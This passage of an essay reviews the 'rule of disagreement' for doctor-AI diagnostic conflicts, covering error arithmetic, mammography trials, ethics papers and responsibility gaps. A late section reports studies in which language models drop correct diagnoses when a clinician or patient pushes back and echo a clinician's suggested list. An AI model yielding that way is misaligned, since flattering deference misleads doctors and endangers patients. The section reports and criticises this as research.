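That range is too pessimistic for the accuracy one would hope for in a hospital. If a doctor and an AI were each right 80% of the time, they would be wrong together in 4% of cases, and at 90% the figure would fall to 1%. It would reach 30% if, for example, one were right half the time and the other only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The article grants that the rule of disagreement seems sufficient when the AI is more than 95% accurate, but later calls the rule "clinically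 hazardous".

But the multiplication is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the doctor's mistakes and the AI's are independent, and they may well not be. A faint tumour is hard for both to detect, and developers often train an AI on doctors' diagnoses, so it can learn their mistakes.

In an invented example, a doctor and an AI each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no diagnostic questions, and each gets 100 wrong. Their errors are independent in one version of the example, while in the other they share 50 errors.

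| | Independent errors | 50 shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Doctor and AI disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |

With independent errors, the rule sends 180 cases to a second physician and misses 10 errors. With 50 shared errors, it sends only 100 cases and misses 50 errors, even though doctor and AI are as accurate as before. A hospital that tracked only the rate of disagreement would think things had improved. If doctor and AI shared all 100 errors, they would never disagree, so the rule would correct none of the errors.

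To consult a second physician every time, the hospital in the example would need 820 extra consultations if errors were independent. These would find at most 10 further mistakes, which is 82 consultations per mistake. With 50 shared errors, it would need 900 extra consultations to find at most 50, or 18 per mistake. The actual numbers per mistake would be higher, because the second physician would make some of the same mistakes. So the case for a second physician after agreement is weak if errors are independent and much stronger if they overlap. The overlap is limited, however, because doctor and AI can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate of the two is wrong.

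In a false confirmation, the physician was already wrong before the AI agreed, so the harm comes from extra confidence or from not consulting a human colleague who might have noticed the mistake. Comparing the rule with an ordinary second opinion therefore also requires knowing how often two doctors make the same mistake, which Rosenbacke and colleagues don't estimate. For the melanoma study, they again multiply average error rates, 19.6% for the AI and 33.8% for the clinicians, to get 6.6%, without counting the cases in which both were wrong.

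Their advice lies between the rule and consulting a second physician every time, which they consider impractical. They advise physicians to make their own diagnosis first and then compare the factors behind it with those in the AI's explanation. Physicians should also consider asking a colleague after agreement as well as after conflict, depending on how uncertain they are, what is at stake and what the patient wants. This is sensible, but it relies on the physician's sense of uncertainty, which a false confirmation can reduce. It would be safer to have physicians record how sure they are before they see the AI's answer.

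Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest a pop-up reminder that the AI's confirmation could be wrong. They think it implausible that this would do harm, but as far as they knew, nobody had tested it. In the invented example, the reminder would appear on 81 correct diagnoses for every wrong one if the doctor's and the AI's errors were independent, and on 17 for every wrong one if they shared 50 errors, so doctors might soon stop reading it. Elsewhere in the thesis, Rosenbacke raises the opposite possibility, that a doctor who has to consider whether both doctor and AI are wrong will abandon a correct diagnosis.

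### The Swedish mammography trial

In the largest of these studies, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women attending breast screening in Sweden to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many interval cancers followed. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

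The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 1.76. The researchers had set out to show that AI would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the result met that test, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* that the AI group needed 61,248 readings, compared with 109,692 in the control group.

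This result is not a success for the rule of disagreement, because the trial allocated second readings by the AI's risk score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 before any radiologist read it. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw after a first look at the unmarked images.

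Under the rule, the radiologists would have seen the score only after making their own diagnosis. About a tenth of examinations receive a score of 10, so treating that score as a positive diagnosis is generous, but even then the trial's procedure differs from the rule whenever the radiologist is suspicious. If the score was 10, the trial required a second reading although the radiologist and the AI agreed. If it was lower, they disagreed, but the trial did not require a second reading and let the radiologist choose whether to refer the case to a consensus meeting.

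Despite the worry about mistaken agreement, the trial gives some evidence that a hospital can do without the second reader in many cases. Most women in the AI group had a low or intermediate score and only one radiologist. If the radiologist and the AI had often missed the same cancers, many of these should have appeared later as interval cancers, but the AI group did not have more interval cancers overall. This isn't decisive, because AI could have helped radiologists find more cancers in the other examinations, offsetting extra misses in those with one reader.

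The standard procedure also lends some support to Lang's doubt about second opinions. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, and two radiologists met to reassess a case only if the findings were difficult or equivocal. Most second readings therefore did not include a discussion, which is the step an AI would have been unable to join.

Another mammography study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a procedure closer to the rule. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read the images without knowing the AI's result, and a case with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. The AI's disagreement therefore made doctors discuss cases they would otherwise have passed as normal. But two radiologists read every woman's images, so the study could not show what happens when an AI's agreement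 replaces the second radiologist's reading.

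## Later accounts of disagreement between doctors and AI

The rule of disagreement applies to every contradiction between doctor and AI, whatever its cause. In their companion paper, Kempt and colleagues sort conflicts by cause and let the physician-in-charge settle some of them alone. The paper went online in March 2022, but they had submitted it in May 2021, so it is not a reply to the commentaries.

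### Mistakes, malfunctions and disagreements

Kempt and colleagues use three breast-cancer cases to distinguish disagreements from mistakes and malfunctions. In the first, a physician copies the patient's treatment history wrongly and plans a first-time treatment, while the AI has the history right. This is a mistake, because the error is the physician's. In the second, the AI reports late-stage cancer with little hope of recovery, although the patient feels well, and the system is soon found to have misread her images. This is a malfunction. In the third, the physician thinks the patient has no cancer, but the AI reports an early stage of the disease. This is a disagreement, because neither has made an obvious error and the physician can see how the AI's result might be reasonable.

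In the first two cases, the side without the error should prevail without discussion. But the physician has to know which kind of conflict it is. This is clear almost at once in the examples, but a doctor who can't see the tumour that an AI has flagged may need a biopsy to find out. The categories are therefore more useful for reviewing a case afterwards than for deciding what to do at the time.

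Kempt and colleagues fear that physicians under pressure from a machine will stop proposing rare diagnoses, or will wait for the machine's diagnosis and simply accept it. But they don't want to eliminate conflict, because they think the right kind can improve a diagnosis. Here they follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who called conflict "the gadfly of thought".

The right kind of disagreement is a meaningful one. Between people, this requires each side to accept that the other's view is reasonable and that its own knowledge is limited. Each side must also give reasons, so a person who refuses to explain a claim is not disagreeing meaningfully. A machine can't recognise its own limits, so a disagreement with AI is meaningful if the physician can understand how the diagnosis came about, or at least "read an evidential assessment into" it.

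That is a lower standard than Kempt and Nagel set when they argued for the rule. There, they treated the need to read reasons into an output as a weakness of the machine. Kempt and colleagues go further with radiomics, which extracts patterns from scans that doctors can't see. They allow even a surprising result to count if the physician deliberately ordered the analysis, but ordering a test doesn't make its result easier to understand.

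Kempt and colleagues argue that the physician may break the tie in a meaningful disagreement, because only the physician can take responsibility for the decision. They call this the "prerogative to be wrong". The physician still needs adequate reasons for rejecting the AI's diagnosis, just as for rejecting a colleague's. Kempt and colleagues describe this as an ethical duty to consider the evidence, which doesn't imply that the machine knows as much as the doctor.

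One could combine this with the rule, so that the physician decides alone when the AI's result is interpretable enough and calls a second physician when it isn't. Kempt and colleagues don't propose this division, but it would fill a gap in their account, which gives little guidance on an accurate system whose results nobody can interpret. The drawback is that a physician who decides alone is already a party to the disagreement and may have a good-sounding reason for a wrong diagnosis, while a second physician has not yet committed to either side.

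Kempt and colleagues also separate responsibility from blame. Suppose two physicians make the same wrong diagnosis, but one of them consulted an AI, which agreed. They think this physician deserves less blame for having used the best means available, but remains responsible because of their role. That seems fair if the AI served as a check. But reducing blame also gives physicians a motive to seek the AI's agreement, which is one of the habits Kempt and colleagues fear. The reduction should therefore depend on whether the physician reached a diagnosis before consulting the AI.

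### Should disagreements follow a protocol?

Pozzi and colleagues want to leave even more to the circumstances. They divide existing proposals into deferring to the AI, overruling it, and asking for a second opinion, and they use the rule of disagreement as their example of the third. They think each can be right in some cases, but none works as a general answer.

They test all three on an invented patient, a 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, in this case a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Blood thinners are the usual treatment, but the patient has a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease. The evidence is mixed on whether such small clots need treatment when the risk of bleeding is high. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER, which performs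 about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers close monitoring without drugs. The patient seems stable and is worried about blood thinners after bad experiences with them.

Dr Parker would ignore what she had learned from the patient if she deferred to PE-TER, and would lose what it had drawn from the records of similar patients if she simply overruled it. Pozzi and colleagues complain that guidelines and the European Union's AI Act require that humans be able to overrule AI but do not specify when they should. Consulting a second physician would take time that an embolism patient may not have, and that physician could propose a third treatment and might have the same biases as the first. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker could instead choose a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. She would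 then take PE-TER's recommendation into account without following it.

Kempt and Nagel can reply that Dr Parker and PE-TER agree on the diagnosis, so the rule as written requires nothing. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is about diagnosis but think it can be extended to treatment, and their objections apply to that extension. A compromise like Dr Parker's is also harder to find when the question is whether a patient has cancer.

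*Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, a short piece by Pozzi and Jongsma based on a discussion in Oxford in May 2025, offers a better test of the rule. In its example, a 68-year-old has symptoms that could come from the heart or the digestive system. The physician suspects the digestive system and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI flags a probable cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. The rule applies here and looks sensible. The physician can keep the patient under observation while a colleague reviews the case, and the delay is minor compared with sending a heart patient home.

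The objection about time also applies to some of the responses Pozzi and colleagues recommend, such as gathering more evidence or repeating the diagnostic process. They also mention referral to a different specialist, which is close to a second opinion. Doctors seem inclined to do all of these things. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* surveyed cardiologists, who most often said they would order further investigations if an AI contradicted them about coronary artery disease. Asking a colleague was also a common answer, and only a few would do nothing. A sensible version of the rule might let the physician order a test first if it could settle the question quickly.

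Pozzi and colleagues attribute four assumptions to all three approaches:

- Doctors should always resolve a disagreement with AI.
- The party with epistemic authority should prevail.
- Agreement between doctor and AI is unproblematic.
- A disagreement makes doctor and AI opponents.

On the first point, a doctor who leaves a disagreement open still has to decide whether to give the drug. The second point fits poorly, because Pozzi and colleagues define an epistemic authority as someone whose word gives others a reason to disregard further evidence, but a second physician looks at the evidence again and gives reasons. The third point fairly describes the rule and repeats Jongsma and Sand's earlier objection. The fourth is hard to reconcile with the companion paper, in which Kempt and colleagues already welcome conflict.

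Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can cover every disagreement, because the causes vary too much. Doctor and AI may have different evidence, or weigh the same evidence differently. They may also disagree about values even when both are cautious, as when PE-TER guards against the clot and Dr Parker against the bleeding. This is a good argument against a protocol that dictates the answer, but Kempt and Nagel's rule requires only a conversation with a colleague. Pozzi and colleagues also fault the guidelines on overruling for leaving too much to the doctor's discretion, yet their own conclusion does too. A tired doctor who feels certain is the most likely to decide that a case needs no discussion. A default rule with exceptions for emergencies would meet most of their objections.

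*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a legal article from 2026, supports a similar structured procedure whose form depends on the clinical context. It warns that review by a second physician uses resources and may add subjectivity. It also rejects asking patients to choose between doctor and machine when they can't assess either. That rejection is right for a question such as whether a shadow is a tumour. But Dr Parker's patient is well placed to say how much risk of bleeding is acceptable, provided somebody explains that there are two recommendations. Kempt and Nagel's rule doesn't require anyone to tell the patient this.

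The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the piece by Pozzi and colleagues as a target article. The journal invites commentaries on such articles, but none on this one seem to have appeared yet.

### Can language models exchange reasons?

Kempt and Nagel argued in 2021 that a machine can neither give reasons for its diagnosis nor respond to a doctor's reasons. Language models can now write out the findings that support a diagnosis, answer objections and revise the result. Their explanations may not show how they reached the diagnosis, but Kempt and Nagel don't ask that of doctors either. A physician can check a model's written reasons against the evidence, as they would an absent colleague's notes. So the claim that machines can't give reasons no longer holds for these systems. It is harder to tell whether they respond to a doctor's reasons, since a model may change its answer because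 of the argument or only because the doctor objected.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in 21 configurations on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the first experiment, they gave a model either the case alone or the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and instructed it to analyse the case independently. An expert version of the list included the correct diagnosis, while a misleading version left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take.

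The expert list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though the models may have copied some of these diagnoses. The misleading list lowered it by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and close to zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Despite the instructions, the models' answers also became more similar to the expert's list as a whole. The share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

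The rule guards only against physicians copying the AI. A language model can also copy the physician, who may naturally type a suspected diagnosis into the question. If the model agrees, it is then partly repeating the physician's own view. To get two independent opinions, a hospital would have to keep each diagnosis hidden until both were recorded.

In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues had each model choose a final diagnosis and then challenged it. If the model was wrong, a simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis. If it was right, the clinician argued for a plausible but wrong one. The results for some of the models were as follows:

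| Model | Wrong at first, then switched to the correct diagnosis | Right at first, then switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama changed their diagnoses in response to almost any argument, so a physician would learn nothing from persuading them. Qwen3 Thinking rarely changed its diagnosis. With reasoning, GPT-5 was roughly four times as likely to accept a correction as to abandon a correct diagnosis, but it still rejected nearly three-quarters of the corrections. This comparison is rough because the two rates come from different sets of cases, and the cases a model first got wrong were probably harder.

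Lopez and colleagues also varied the clinician's arguments. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 16.5% of cases when the clinician merely asserted another one, and in 45.7% when the clinician added supporting reasons. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched more often after a bare assertion (73.9%) than after an argument (42.9%). In 20 of the 21 configurations, plausible wrong diagnoses were more persuasive than implausible ones. Most of the models were therefore sensitive to the quality of an argument, which Kempt and Nagel thought a machine could not be, but many were not sensitive enough. A careful colleague might also sometimes be persuaded by a plausible argument, but no doctors took the same test, so it is unclear how much worse the models were.

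Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, studied how models respond to objections that contain no new evidence. They gave nine language models 1,391 cases, and another model played a patient who insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations on average, and changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7%. When the patient voiced doubt without proposing an alternative, the models changed an average of 65.0% of their leading diagnoses. Some models also accepted diseases that the researchers had made up.

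Newer models did better, though not well. When the patient proposed a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. They changed their leading diagnosis more often, in 29.5% and 41.5% of these conversations respectively, and often to a diagnosis that neither the patient nor the model had proposed at first. Manoranjan and colleagues had switched off the models' thinking modes, so the results may be worse than they would be in a hospital that left them on. A physician's doubt also usually deserves more weight than a patient's, so it would be reasonable for a model to sometimes change its diagnosis after a physician objects.

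Under the rule, a model that changes its answer too easily is a particular problem. If it contradicts the physician but then agrees when the physician says its diagnosis can't be right, the disagreement disappears and nobody calls a second physician. The rule should therefore apply to the AI's first answer. The physician could still discuss the case with the model and might notice something new, but a second physician should be consulted anyway.

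### Sharing responsibility with hospitals and developers

An AI model can't be held responsible for its mistakes, however well it handles arguments. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the *BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) complain that doctors increasingly have to answer for those mistakes instead. In their example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. An endocrinologist who overrides the tool has to document and justify the decision, reassure the patient, and may be liable if the tool was right. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are short of time and can't reliably catch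 the errors of opaque systems.

The same complaint applies to the rule of disagreement. It gives the endocrinologist a colleague to share the decision with, but the colleague is another busy doctor, and the company that made the tool has no part in the process. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The rule supports the doctor's authority, but it doesn't teach doctors about the system and it takes up more of their time.

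In *Should Physicians Take the Rap?*, Lang, Kostick-Quenet, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians disagreed about whether opaque AI creates responsibility gaps, but all held the physician responsible for using it. It was sometimes unclear whether they considered this fair or merely inevitable.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose dividing responsibility. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to a more accurate AI system, which classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist doesn't recommend a biopsy, the tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Lang et al. think the radiologist bears some but not all of the responsibility, because the decision was a joint product of doctor and machine.

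They divide what is left over into four gaps, each with a task that someone has to take on. Hospitals and their staff should explain the system's results to patients and answer for harm that has already occurred. Developers should anticipate where the system will fail and prevent the same error from happening again. In the example, the radiologist would tell the family about relying on the system and apologise, the hospital might help with the family's costs, and the company would use the error to improve its product.

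The three authors argue that people should accept responsibility for failures that weren't their fault, because everyone involved chose to build or use a system that they knew would sometimes fail in ways nobody could predict or explain. Refusing would therefore be wrong, although they don't think it would be blameworthy. This goes further than the companion paper, which separates the physician's responsibility from blame but assigns no duties to anyone else. It also covers the machine's contribution, for which the rule of disagreement makes no one responsible. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a bereaved family would need a claim that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. A company could decline its share without deserving blame, and the three authors leave the law and policy to others.

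In the radiologist's case, the rule would have required a second physician, who might have supported the biopsy. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby call this kind of tie-breaking a "band aid" that won't keep up as AI improves, since the second doctor may make the same mistakes as the first. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the investor Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping humans in the loop may worsen care, because AI alone could outperform doctors who use it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) confirms that AI alone can already outperform doctors who use it on complex medical reasoning tasks, but adds that these tasks don't cover all of clinical work.

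Contrary to the Khoslas and Emanuel, 99% of physicians in a survey that EMARKETER cites said that physicians should keep the final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. If hospitals let AI diagnose on its own, there would be no physician-in-charge to answer for the result, and lawmakers would have to divide that responsibility between the hospital and the developer.
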